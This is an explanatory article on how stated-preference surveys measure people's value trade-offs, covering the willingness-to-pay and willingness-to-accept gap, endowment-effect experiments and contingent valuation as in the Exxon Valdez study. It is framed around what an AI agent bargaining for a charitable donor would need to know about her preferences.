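# Measuring people's value trade-offs with stated-preference surveys, and how far an AI delegate can rely on them

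## What a trade-off between values is and how surveys measure it

Stated-preference methods are survey techniques for finding out how much of one thing people would give up to have more of another. Researchers describe a change, such as cleaner water in a river or a smaller risk of illness, and ask people what they would pay for it or which of several options they would choose. They use the answers to estimate the rate at which people would trade one thing for the other. Economists use these methods mostly for things that have no price because nobody sells them. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017), a set of recommendations by twelve specialists, puts the number of such studies at 7,500 or more by 2011, in fields including transport, health and marketing.

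A newer use for these rates is to tell software what someone wants. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents as systems that act on their own in digital settings to pursue the goals of a person or firm, the principal. An agent that bargains for its principal is a delegate, and its mandate is the instructions and limits the principal sets.

Suppose a donor named Ana cares about both protecting forest and relieving poverty. She shares a charitable fund with other donors who weigh the two causes differently, and she wants an AI agent to bargain on her behalf over how to spend it. What does the agent need to know about her?

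### The exchange rate between two values

The CORE Econ textbook's *Indifference curves and the marginal rate of substitution* describes a student, Alexei, who cares about his free time and his exam grade. He is equally content with 15 hours of free time a day and a grade of 84, 16 hours and 75, 17 and 67, 18 and 60, 19 and 54, or 20 and 50. A line through these combinations is an indifference curve. Its slope, taken as a positive number, is the marginal rate of substitution, which is the number of grade points he would give up for one more hour. He would give up 9 points for the sixteenth hour but only 4 for the twentieth. Another hour is worth fewer points to him when he has more free time and a lower grade.

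An exchange rate between values is a rate of this kind. In symbols it is a ratio,

rate = (extra utility from one more unit of A) ÷ (extra utility from one more unit of B),

where utility is a score that goes up whenever a person prefers what she has. Nobody can observe the score, and its size means nothing, since any other scoring that keeps the same order of preference gives the same ratio.

Suppose that Ana's score is the number of hectares of forest protected multiplied by the number of households helped. The fund now provides for 1,000 hectares and 500 households, so her rate is 500 ÷ 1,000, or half a household per hectare. She would be just as content with 2,000 hectares and 250 households, because the product is the same, but her rate there would be an eighth of a household per hectare. A delegate that applied the first rate to every deal would trade all 500 households for another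 1,000 hectares, while Ana would give up at most 250.

Policy analysts meet the same problem with the value of a statistical life. If a rule lowered the risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it would prevent one death on average. If each person would pay $100 for that reduction, the group would pay $10 million per death avoided. That doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) tells its analysts not to write "value of life", because the figure describes a trade-off between money and small changes in risk.

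### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose another donor's agent proposes 100 fewer hectares of forest and 30 more households. To decide whether to accept, Ana's delegate needs to know the rate at which she would trade hectares for households, not just that she ranks forest above poverty. Near the present mix, 100 hectares are worth a little over 50 households to her, so 30 is too few and 60 would be a gain. If the other donor cares enough about poverty to put in more of his own money, the delegate can also use the rate to work out how much more he would have to add for Ana to accept.

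A complete ranking of every possible package would hold the same information, since an indifference curve only joins packages that tie. But no one can write out that ranking. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of the Netflix catalogue, which would be impractical to rank in full even for someone who could do it in principle. A trade-off rate summarizes the ranking and also applies to packages that nobody thought of beforehand, but only near the point where someone measured it.

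They also observe that some principals are much easier to act for than others. A person selling a house wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know only one trade-off. A buyer may care about dozens of things at once, and small errors in reporting them can add up. Ana has only two causes to weigh, but she has probably never had to say how many families a hectare is worth, whereas sellers and buyers have dealt with money and time all their lives. According to Shahidi and colleagues, a delegate can go wrong here either because the principal cannot fully say what she wants or because the agent misreads what she said. Survey methods apply mainly to the first problem.

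### Paying and being paid

Surveys usually put the trade in money. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement or avoid a loss. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take as compensation for a loss, or for going without an improvement. Let v(Q, y) be the utility Ana gets from forest in state Q and an income of y, and let a programme move the forest from Q₀ to a better state Q₁. Then

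v(Q₁, y − WTP) = v(Q₀, y)  and  v(Q₀, y + WTA) = v(Q₁, y).

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the amount a person could pay for a better forest and be exactly as happy as she was before. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the amount she would have to receive not to mind going without it. The two measures have different starting points. The EPA expects them to be close when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and the good has substitutes, but they can be far apart for some environmental goods.

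Most surveys use money as an intermediate unit to work out the rate between two values that people never trade directly. The EPA uses dollars because they make it easy to compare and add up benefits, and grants that the choice of unit "has no theoretical significance". If Ana would pay $40 to protect another 100 hectares, and also $40 to help another 50 households, the dollars cancel and her rate is again half a household per hectare. An error in either dollar amount carries over into the rate.

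### Values that leave no trace

Where possible, economists infer people's preferences from what they do rather than by asking them, an approach called revealed preference. For example, hikers spend money and time to reach a forest, and buyers pay more for a house with clean air. These choices are evidence of how much people value using the forest and the clean air, which economists call use values.

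Non-use value, also called passive-use or existence value, is the value a person places on the existence of something she will never visit or use. Economists once did not account for it. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, traces the change to John Krutilla, who argued in the 1960s that a preference for leaving a valley wild is as much an economic preference as one for damming it, since either choice means giving up the other. Non-use value was hard to measure because someone who values a distant forest but never visits it buys nothing from which a researcher could infer how much she values it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, repeat a saying among economists that passive use "leaves no behavioral trace".

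Donations are poor evidence of how much people value a forest, because a forest saved by other people's gifts is there for everyone, including those who gave nothing. Someone who values it highly may sensibly wait for others to pay. Johnston and colleagues count this free riding among the problems of using real payments as a benchmark for public goods, and they conclude that stated-preference surveys are the only known way to estimate non-use values. Most of what Ana cares about is non-use value, since she will not visit the forest or meet the families.

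### Three ways of asking

Contingent valuation, first applied in 1963, is the oldest of the methods in environmental economics. Researchers describe one change in detail and ask people what it is worth to them. Today the question is usually a vote, such as "Would you support this programme if it cost your household $40?" Different people see different costs, and the share voting yes at each cost shows how the value people place on the change varies across the group. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario described, including who would carry out the programme and how people would pay.

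In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between packages. One package might protect 500 hectares of forest, help 200 poor households and cost $30, while another protects 200 hectares, helps 400 households and costs $50. These features are called attributes, and their values are called levels. Because researchers control how the levels vary, they can estimate how much each attribute influenced the choices, and thus the rate at which respondents trade forest protection for poverty relief, from one questionnaire.

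Conjoint analysis is a family of methods in which people rate, rank or choose whole packages of features, and the analyst then works out the weight of each feature. A firm might use it to find out what buyers would pay for a longer battery life. It comes from mathematical psychology and marketing, and the choice experiment developed from it. Mullarkey (1999), in *Lessons Learned*, treats it as closely related to contingent valuation and judges it by the same standards.

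### Judging an answer when nobody knows the truth

Those standards have to work without a known true value to check answers against. Ana's true WTP is the sum that would leave her exactly indifferent, and Bishop and Boyle (2018) point out in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation* that indifference is a state of mind no one can observe. Psychologists have the same difficulty measuring intelligence and prejudice, and valuation researchers borrowed their vocabulary.

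A survey measure is reliable if its results vary little when it is repeated, and valid if those results are unbiased. Bishop and Boyle compare a measure that is reliable but not valid to an archer whose arrows land close together but away from the bull's eye. Researchers test reliability by asking the same question again later, though answers can also change because circumstances have changed. When a survey about an oil spill in Spain gave a lower value in 2009 than in 2006, the investigators attributed the drop to the recession rather than to the questionnaire.

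There are three kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity is a judgement about whether the questionnaire describes the good, the payment and the decision clearly, and whether the rest of the study's procedure suits the value it is meant to estimate. If nobody tells Ana how long the forest will stay protected, she will make her own assumption, and the researcher won't know what she has valued.

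Construct validity concerns the results and has two parts. Theoretical validity means that answers vary as theory predicts. For example, fewer people should vote yes as the cost rises, and people should value more forest at least as much as less. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same value agree. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods may be wrong in the same direction.

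Researchers test criterion validity by comparing survey answers with something closer to the truth, usually payments of real money. They use this comparison to look for hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Johnston and colleagues note that where such a criterion exists, there may be little need for the survey.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied the scheme to six AI models, giving each a published water-quality survey and telling it to advise a household on how to vote. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, recommended yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000, which fails the most basic theoretical test. It had given typical figures between $575 and $1,650 when asked in an earlier round for the highest tax worth paying, so it also failed on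 convergence. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score, but their values were about four and six times the human averages. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing the tests shows that answers are coherent but leaves open whether they are correct, and the same seems to be true of human answers.

These survey methods were designed to measure the values of groups. Johnston and colleagues state explicitly that a study's validity cannot be established from individual responses, only by comparing the whole sample with earlier findings. This limitation is acceptable to an agency that wants the average value people place on a wetland. But Ana's delegate acts for one person, and a method that is sound on average may still be badly wrong about her.

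### Is there a rate to find?

A survey answer can be biased only if there is a true value for it to differ from. Economists generally assume there is one. The EPA, for example, bases its guidance on the assumption that people have consistent preferences, while acknowledging research that questions it. On this view, people have preferences before anyone asks about them, and a good enough question reveals them. If Ana gives different rates on two days, and nothing in her life or the fund has changed, then at least one of the rates mismeasures her preference, and the remedy is to ask more and better questions.

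The rival view is that people often construct their answer when they are asked. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces this view with a story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them and the second calls them as they are, so both assume that there is a fact about the pitch. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third umpire, citing experiments in which equivalent questions produced systematically different answers.

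The views make different predictions. If preferences are there to uncover, they should stay the same when the wording changes but the options don't (description invariance), and when the task changes, say from choosing to pricing (procedure invariance), apart from noise and correctable error. If people construct their preferences, the answers should shift with the question in regular ways, and averaging will not remove the shift. Which view is right may also depend on the subject. A person can have a settled view of what an hour of her time is worth but none about hectares and households.

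People who hold the constructed view can still use surveys. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that society needs money values for environmental damage and that these should be based on people's expressed preferences. They object to asking for a single overall sum, which they think is more mentally demanding than respondents can realistically manage.

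## Choosing the starting point: paying to gain or being paid to give up

Before asking Ana to value 100 hectares of forest, researchers must choose whether to ask the most she would pay to gain them (willingness to pay, or WTP) or the least she would accept to give them up (willingness to accept, or WTA). If the two answers are nearly equal, a delegate can use one number for both gains and losses. Standard economic theory allows the answers to differ because of income and substitution effects, but experiments repeatedly show gaps that neither effect can explain.

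### What standard theory predicts

A person who receives compensation ends up richer than one who pays, and richer people may put a higher money value on the same good. Robert Willig showed in 1976 that, for changes in price, this income effect leaves the two measures close together under a wide range of conditions. Suppose Ana earns $50,000 a year, and her utility is the logarithm of her income plus a fixed bonus if the forest is safe. Then

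WTA = WTP ÷ (1 − WTP/income).

If she would pay $40, she would accept $40.03. Even if she would pay $5,000, a tenth of her income, she would accept $5,556.

Many economists assumed that much the same held for changes in the amount of a good, such as hectares of forest. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that for these changes the gap also depends on whether the good has substitutes. Ana can't pay more than her income allows, but she can ask for any amount to give up the forest, and if nothing that money buys can make up for it, no sum will be enough.

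To see how this works, let her utility be −y⁻ʳ − cQ⁻ʳ, where y is her income, Q is the amount of forest and c is a constant. The higher r is, the worse money is at replacing forest. If p is her WTP and a is her WTA, both as shares of her income, the definitions of the two measures give

(1 − p)⁻ʳ + (1 + a)⁻ʳ = 2.

The table holds her WTP at $5,000 and makes the forest harder and harder to replace.

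| r | Her WTA |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | $5,556 |
| 1 | $6,250 |
| 4 | about $10,200 |
| 6 | about $21,400 |
| 7 | no sum is enough |

When the stakes are small, the good has to be almost irreplaceable for this to matter. If Ana would pay $40, r would have to be about 600 before she asked for $80. So standard theory allows a large gap when someone could lose a great deal of something unique, but not when the good is cheap and sold in shops.

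### Mugs, tokens and chocolate bars

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested the prediction with 44 students at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens, which the experimenters redeemed for cash at a rate that differed from student to student. The tokens changed hands as often as theory predicts. The experimenters then gave every other student a coffee mug that cost $6 in the university bookstore and ran four markets, one of which they later picked at random to count. If owning a mug made no difference to its value, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold in each market. Only a fifth of that number sold, and the median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer offered. Trade did not increase as the students gained practice over the four rounds.

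This is the endowment effect, in which people seem to value a thing more once they own it. Because the tokens traded under the same rules, trading costs or confusion about the rules cannot easily explain it. To rule out bluffing, the experimenters also ran a version with 59 students in which a random draw set the price. Each student marked the prices at which they would trade, and since their answers could not affect the price, they had nothing to gain by misstating their value. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25.

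Another version separated the reluctance to sell from the reluctance to pay. Of 77 students, some could sell a mug they had just received and some could buy one. The rest, the choosers, had no mug and picked between a mug and a sum of cash at each price. The median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. An income effect cannot explain the gap between sellers and choosers, because both groups face the same options and leave with either a mug or money. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from reluctance to give up the mug, and very little from reluctance to part with money. In a repeat with 117 students and price tags left on the mugs, the medians for sellers, choosers and buyers were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00, so those buyers were somewhat reluctant to pay.

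The experimenters then used bargaining to test the Coase theorem, which says that if there are no transaction costs, a good will end up with whoever values it most (income effects aside), no matter who owned it first. Thirty-five pairs of students first bargained over a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other student, and 29 pairs made a deal. The same pairs then bargained over a bar of Swiss chocolate that one student in each pair had won by chance. About half of the bars should therefore have changed hands, but only seven did. The students had as much time as they wanted, so a faster or more patient negotiator probably would not have made many more deals.

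Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, suspected that people misunderstand what the experimenter is asking. A student may name a high selling price out of habit, as sellers do in a market, without seeing that in the experiment it can only hurt her. Plott and Zeiler kept answers anonymous and trained people at length in how the random price works before asking for any values. Under these conditions they found no gap.

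Isoni, Loomes and Sugden complicated this in a reassessment under the same title. They pointed to data that Plott and Zeiler had collected in the same study but not published, in which a gap persisted for lottery tickets. Their own experiment also found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs. Plott and Zeiler (2011), in their *Reply*, answered that their question had been about goods such as mugs, where the right procedures can make the gap appear or disappear. But when Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried to replicate the mug result in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, the gap remained, even among people who had never made a plainly bad choice in the paid practice rounds. Misunderstanding may well widen the gap in some studies, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

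### How large the gap is for different goods

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. The mean ratio of WTA to WTP was 7.17, but the median was only 2.60, because a few very large ratios pulled up the mean. Both figures exclude a ratio of 2,858 from the first round of an experiment on food contaminated with salmonella. The less a good resembled something people ordinarily buy, the higher its ratio was. Public goods and health and safety had the highest ratios, ordinary private goods came next, and goods close to money had the lowest. Using real payments instead of hypothetical ones made no significant difference to the ratio.

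Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, repeated the exercise with newer studies and analysed the logarithm of the ratio, which gives extreme values less influence. Their ratio was 3.28 overall and 6.23 for environmental goods. They confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary goods and that hypothetical payment is not the only cause. The gap was also smaller where people had experience of valuing the good, in real markets or through repeated trials. Incentive-compatible procedures were associated with larger gaps in the older review but smaller gaps in this one. This conflict matters for the argument that misunderstanding causes the gap, because if it does, better procedures should shrink the gap.

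Estimates of the ratio vary even within one field. Tunçel and Hammitt found a ratio of 5.09 for health and safety together. Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, looked only at healthcare and found a mean ratio of 1.73 across 15 estimates, while all the ratios in their review ranged from 0.60 to 4.01. They also obtained the individual answers from six of the 13 papers, which gave a ratio of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.28). That calculation had to leave out everyone who answered zero to either question, and they warn that the treatment of zeros changes the result considerably.

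People who refuse to sell at any price also make average WTA hard to measure. Horowitz and McConnell excluded one study because 81% of its respondents would not accept the trade under any condition. Leaving such respondents out makes the average too low, but no finite number can represent their answers.

### Two prices from the same person

Most of these studies compare one group of buyers with a different group of sellers. This shows that the average selling price is higher, but Ana's delegate needs to know whether her selling price can be predicted from her buying price. Chapman, Dean and colleagues asked the same people for both prices in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023). They ran four surveys between 2015 and 2020 with 4,000 adults, in samples built to represent the US population.

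The good was a lottery ticket. One version had an even chance of paying 10,000 points or nothing, which made it worth about $5 on average, at roughly 1,000 points to the dollar. In the selling question, people owned the ticket and decided at each price on a list whether to keep or sell it. In the buying question, they had 10,000 points and decided at each price whether to spend some of them on the ticket. One question came near the start of the survey and the other near the end, in random order. Everyone answered both questions for two different tickets, and the researchers paid people according to randomly drawn choices, so a careless answer could cost them money.

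On average, people wanted 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. This gap is in the usual direction and small, as one would expect for a good so close to money. But only 58% of respondents named a higher price as sellers, while 12% named the same price twice and 30% named a higher price as buyers. That last share may include some people with no gap, because the prices on the list were some distance apart, and it falls to as little as 15% under other ways of coding the answers.

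The more surprising result concerns how the two prices go together. One would expect a person who pays a lot for a ticket to ask a lot for it too. Instead the correlation between WTP and WTA was −0.08 for each ticket, and −0.11 after a correction for random error in the answers. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one price could be read off exactly from the other, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation at all.)

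These answers were not random, although random answers would also produce a correlation near zero. People who asked a high price for one ticket tended to ask a high price for the other, and the same was true of buying. Across the surveys' measures, the correlation between two versions of the same question ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. About six months after the first survey, 1,465 of its 2,000 respondents answered again, and their new answers correlated only moderately with their earlier ones, at 0.33 to 0.44. Still, a person's selling price from six months earlier predicted her current selling price much better than her current buying price did.

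Multiplying someone's WTP for the $5 ticket by the ratio of the averages, 90/68 or about 1.3, can give a delegate a poor estimate of her WTA. This method predicts a selling price of about $2.65 for a person who would pay $2 and about $6.60 for one who would pay $5. But if buying prices carry almost no information about selling prices, the best guess for both people is the average selling price, about $4.50, so the first prediction is too low and the second too high. The factor would be right for everyone only if the ratio between the two prices were the same for each person, in which case the correlation between them would be 1. These errors mostly cancel out in the total for a large population, but not for one person.

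The correlation is somewhat higher in other samples. Chapman and colleagues found 0.32 among people in the top 5% on a short intelligence test, 0.16 among students in Pittsburgh, and 0.13 when they pooled five earlier studies with 790 people. Horowitz and McConnell cite two older experiments with correlations of 0.35 and 0.24. Even at 0.35, one price accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

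The correlation between people's buying and selling prices may also be higher for forests than for lottery tickets. Everyone in these surveys faced the same chances of the same prizes, so their prices differed mainly because they felt differently about risk. People differ far more in how much they care about forests, and someone who doesn't care at all would presumably give a low answer to both questions. But the ratio of selling price to buying price is larger for environmental goods, and there is no evidence that it is the same for everybody, so if the delegate needs Ana's selling price, someone has to ask her for it.

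### Why sellers ask for more

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained the gap by loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the owner of a mug asks for λ times what it would be worth to her as a gain. A buyer who feels the money she pays as a loss offers only 1/λ of that value, so the ratio of the two prices is λ². With λ = 2, sellers would ask four times what buyers offer. In the experiment with choosers, where paying hardly felt like a loss, the ratio should be closer to λ, and sellers did ask a little over twice as much.

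A loss-averse person will dislike an even chance of winning or losing $5. If loss aversion also causes the gap between buying and selling prices, she should have a wide gap. Chapman and colleagues measured people's dislike of such gambles in three ways. By each measure, about half of the respondents were loss averse, but they did not have wider gaps than the rest, and on one measure their gaps were narrower. Other researchers have found the expected link among students at Brown University and in a German sample of non-students. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, considered loss aversion the leading explanation for the gap, but they wrote ten years before these results.

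The availability of substitutes explains some of the pattern across goods. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two measures converged for candy bars and mugs, which have close substitutes, but not for a reduction in health risk. But substitutes can't explain the whole gap. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that the gap shrank when a substitute was available but remained significant. A lack of substitutes also can't explain why people want more for a lottery ticket than they would pay for it, since the ticket can only bring them money.

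Another possibility is that people are unsure what a thing is worth to them, so they are cautious. Chapman and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks an object might be worth $2 or $5 to her. She won't sell it for less than $5, in case she is giving up something valuable, or pay more than $2 for it, in case she is overpaying. If these low and high values vary independently from person to person, WTP and WTA will be uncorrelated, as they were in the surveys.

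Caution would also explain why the gap is widest for goods that people never buy and narrower for people with experience. That makes it the most promising of these explanations for a case like Ana's. But Chapman and colleagues did not test it directly, and in its basic form it cannot explain why some people would pay more for a ticket than they would sell it for. They mention other explanations that also fit their data, such as a reluctance to sell below the going price because it feels like a bad deal.

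The explanations call for different responses. If Ana hates losing forest, her high selling price is part of what she wants, and the delegate should respect it. If she misunderstood the question, she needs a clearer explanation and some practice. If she is unsure, the gap between her two prices indicates how unsure she is. That gap may shrink once she has thought about the forest or learned more about it.

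### Which question fits which situation

According to Rotteveel and colleagues, the usual rule is to ask for willingness to pay (WTP) when people stand to gain something and willingness to accept (WTA) when they stand to lose it. A patient who might get a new treatment should say what she would pay for it, and a patient who might lose her present treatment should say what would compensate her. Rotteveel and colleagues suggest this may help explain why health systems find it harder to stop paying for a treatment than to refuse to fund it initially.

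What a person already has can depend on who holds the legal right. Suppose a developer would gain $100 by clearing a piece of forest, and Ana would pay $40 to save it but want $200 to let it go. The forest stays if Ana has the right to it, because the developer would not pay her $200, but it is cleared if the developer has the right, because Ana's $40 would not make up for the lost $100. The standard test in cost–benefit analysis is whether the winners could compensate the losers. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, points out that the test has always been ambiguous in this way, and that a large gap between what people would pay and what they would accept makes conflicting results more likely. Horowitz and McConnell estimate, very roughly, that the public would keep seven times as much land from development if it already held the development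 rights as it would if it had to buy them from landowners.

Official guidance has usually recommended WTP questions even for losses, mostly because the answers are lower and easier to defend. But a low answer is risky for a delegate that protects what someone already has, because it would lead the delegate to give up forest for less than Ana would accept.

People's sense of what is theirs doesn't always follow the law. Ericson and Fuster argue that people also judge gains and losses against what they expected, so a forest that someone has promised to protect may already feel like Ana's. In her case the starting point is the fund's present plan of 1,000 hectares and 500 households. If another donor proposes to cut the forest programme, she should say what she would need in return. If the donor proposes to add hectares, she should say what she would give up for them. If the donors are dividing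 new money that nobody has committed yet, she is in the position of the choosers in the mug experiment, and it is better to ask her simply to choose between the two uses of the money.

Trades between two causes need extra care because people gain one thing and give up another at the same time. In an experiment by Knetsch that Ericson and Fuster describe, 90% of people given a chocolate bar kept it when offered a mug in exchange, but only 11% of those given a mug swapped it for the chocolate. Among people who started with neither, 44% chose the chocolate. So the endowment effect can occur even when no money is involved.

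Converting values to money can widen the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose Ana would pay $40 for 100 more hectares and $40 to help 50 more households, but would want $120 to accept the loss of either. If the delegate gives up 100 hectares, it must gain 150 households to make up for her $120 loss, because she values each household gained at $0.80. If it acquires 100 hectares, worth $40 to her, it can give up at most about 17 households, because she values each one lost at $2.40. The threefold gap in dollars becomes a ninefold gap in households, and the delegate would turn down every trade at a rate between these two. It may do better to ask Ana directly how many households would make up for losing 100 hectares and how many she would give up to gain 100, then use her answers as separate selling and buying prices.

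## Asking for one price: contingent valuation

In contingent valuation, researchers ask people to put a price on one change at a time. The question takes only seconds to answer, but most of the work goes into describing the change beforehand, because people can only price the change they believe is on offer.

The best-known contingent valuation study estimated the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska was preparing to sue and wanted a dollar value for the loss to Americans who cared about the Sound but would never use it. Carson and colleagues spent 18 months developing a survey to estimate it.

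### Describing the change

Johnston and colleagues recommend that a questionnaire describe the present situation, the proposed change and what will cause it, in terms people can picture and measure. Words like "high" and "low" help little unless the questionnaire defines them. Ana could put a sensible price on a plan for the fund to buy the logging rights to 100 hectares and hold them for 30 years, but not on "more forest protection".

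In the Alaska survey, this description took up almost half of a 40-minute interview. Interviewers showed maps and photographs and explained that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds. They added that no species was in danger of extinction and that the bird populations should recover within three to five years. A card showing the number of deaths for each mammal species included three species with no known deaths, because some people in early tests had assumed those animals had died too.

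People must also believe that the plan will work. The survey proposed that two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, to prevent accidents and contain any spilled oil. Even after careful explanation, about half of respondents expected a future spill to do more or less damage than the interviewer had described, and about a third doubted that the ships would prevent most of the damage. Carson and colleagues estimated that the median willingness to pay (WTP) would have been $42 instead of $30 if everyone had believed the ships would work.

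The same problem could mislead Ana's delegate. If she would pay $40 for a programme that she privately thinks has an even chance of working, she might pay about $80 for one that was sure to work. A delegate that took $40 as the value of 100 protected hectares would then accept too little money for giving up forest. It needs to ask her what she assumed about the programme as well as what she would pay.

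### Choosing how people would pay

A spill is a loss, so in theory the survey should have asked how much compensation people would want. Carson and colleagues instead asked what people would pay to prevent a second spill, because respondents rarely believe they have a right to sell a public resource.

The next decision was how people would pay. Johnston and colleagues recommend a payment method that is realistic, familiar and impossible to avoid. Taxes don't always qualify, since only some people pay income tax and anyone can reduce their sales tax by buying less. Several studies have used a general rise in the cost of living instead. Researchers shouldn't simply choose the method respondents like best, since people may prefer donations because they can avoid paying them.

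For the Alaska survey, the realistic ways to ask households to pay were a tax and higher oil prices. The researchers chose the tax after Iraq invaded Kuwait and petrol prices became unstable. They also favoured it because in their tests it had produced values equal to or lower than those for oil prices. Whenever two designs seemed equally sound, they chose the one likely to give the lower value, so that Exxon could not accuse them of inflating the damage. For the same reason, they showed no pictures of oiled birds and made the tax a single payment, which is harder for a household to afford than instalments.

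Early testing informed most of these decisions. The researchers held six group discussions, tried out drafts in one-to-one interviews and ran four pilot surveys with a total of 720 people. Johnston and colleagues suggest at least four to six group discussions for most studies, more when the good is unfamiliar, and a pilot survey where the budget allows. Participants should come from the study's target population, since students may understand a questionnaire that other people don't. Pilots also help researchers choose which prices to ask about.

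### Four ways to ask for the amount

Suppose that Ana would pay at most $40 for the forest programme. How much her answer reveals depends on the form of the question.

| Format | What Ana does | What the answer reveals if she is honest | Her incentive to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Names the most she would pay | Exactly $40 | Weak, since a false figure may serve her better |
| Payment card | Picks the most she would pay from a list, such as $10, $30, $50 and $100 | At least $30 but less than $50 | Usually weak, for the same reason |
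| Single yes/no | Votes on the programme at $30 | At least $30 | Strong, under certain conditions |
| Double-bounded | Votes at $30, then at $60 | At least $30 but less than $60 | Strong for the first vote, weaker for the second |

An open-ended question gets an actual number from each person, but researchers now use it less, partly because many people answer zero or name an unrealistically large sum. On a payment card, answers can depend on the range of amounts listed. A single vote on a stated price gives so little information about each person that a study needs hundreds of votes, and the price itself may influence what people think the programme is worth. Johnston and colleagues still recommend the single vote for public goods, mainly because of the incentives it creates.

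### Why a single vote rewards honesty

The argument comes from Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, who asked how a rational person would answer a survey that might affect what happens. Suppose that Ana's yes raises the chance of the programme going ahead by some small amount p, and that she will have to pay the stated cost if it does. What she gains by voting yes instead of no is roughly

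p × (WTP − cost).

This is positive when the programme is worth more to her than it costs and negative when it is worth less. She does best to vote yes at $30 and no at $50. Her vote cannot change the price, so she has nothing to gain by exaggerating. This holds for any p above zero. If she thinks that nobody will act on the survey, p is zero and either answer leaves her equally well off.

The argument therefore holds only if she cares about the outcome, thinks the survey might affect it and expects to pay if the programme goes ahead. Economists call a survey that meets these conditions consequential. Carson (2012) adds in *Contingent Valuation* that the authorities must be able to compel payment and that her answer must not affect what they offer her later. A survey that meets all five conditions gives people the same incentives as a binding referendum.

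If payment is voluntary, the incentive to answer truthfully disappears. Ana can say yes to encourage a fundraising campaign and then leave the giving to others. The cost drops out of the formula, leaving p × WTP, which is positive at any price for anyone who cares about the forest at all.

Open-ended questions have a different weakness, because respondents can sway the average by misstating their values. Suppose a respondent guesses that the programme will cost each household $30 and will go ahead if the average answer is higher. If it is worth $40 to her, she can write $400 to push the average up. If it is worth only $20, she can write zero to pull the average down. According to Johnston and colleagues, the many zeros and very large sums in open-ended surveys fit this kind of strategic answering.

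A follow-up question weakens the incentive because it reveals that the price can change. Someone who has just accepted $30 may refuse $60 even though the programme is worth $70 to her, because she suspects that the government would waste the extra money. Someone who has refused $30 may also refuse $10, because she doubts that anyone could deliver the same programme so cheaply. Both reactions make the estimate too low. But a follow-up also makes the estimate much more precise for the same number of people, so Carson and colleagues asked one. When they left out the second answers, their minimum estimate of the average fell by less than $2, while estimates from fitted curves tended to rise somewhat.

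Ana has less reason to mislead her own delegate, since it will use her answer on her behalf. The delegate could therefore ask her an open-ended question with little risk of a strategic answer, although she may still not know what the programme is worth to her. She would again have an incentive to mislead it if the other donors could see her answers or if her answers affected her share of the costs.

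### People who don't say yes

Before the vote, interviewers in the Alaska survey told people there were good reasons to vote either way, and listed some for voting no. Respondents could also change a yes to a no at the end of the interview. Between 3% and 9%, depending on the price, said they were not sure, and the researchers counted them as voting no. Later studies found that people who choose "no answer" when it is available mostly vote no when it isn't. Johnston and colleagues therefore no longer think every survey needs a "no answer" option.

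Protest answers are harder to deal with. About 18% of the Alaska respondents objected, unprompted, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. Someone who votes no for that reason may still care a great deal about the Sound. Carson and colleagues estimated that without such protests the median would have been $37 instead of $30. But researchers have no agreed rule for identifying protesters, and dropping them can make the sample less representative. Johnston and colleagues advise asking people why they voted as they did and checking how much the treatment of protests affects the result.

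If Ana refuses to pay anything for more forest, her delegate should likewise ask why. She may not value the forest, or she may think the logging company should pay for it. In the second case, the delegate should look for deals in which the company pays and not record the forest as worthless to her.

### The $3 billion estimate and the NOAA panel

In the final Alaska survey, just over 1,000 people each voted on the escort ships at a price of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Support fell from 67% at the lowest price to 34% at the highest, and the estimated median willingness to pay was about $30 per household. Multiplying that by the number of English-speaking households in the country gave a total of $2.8 billion.

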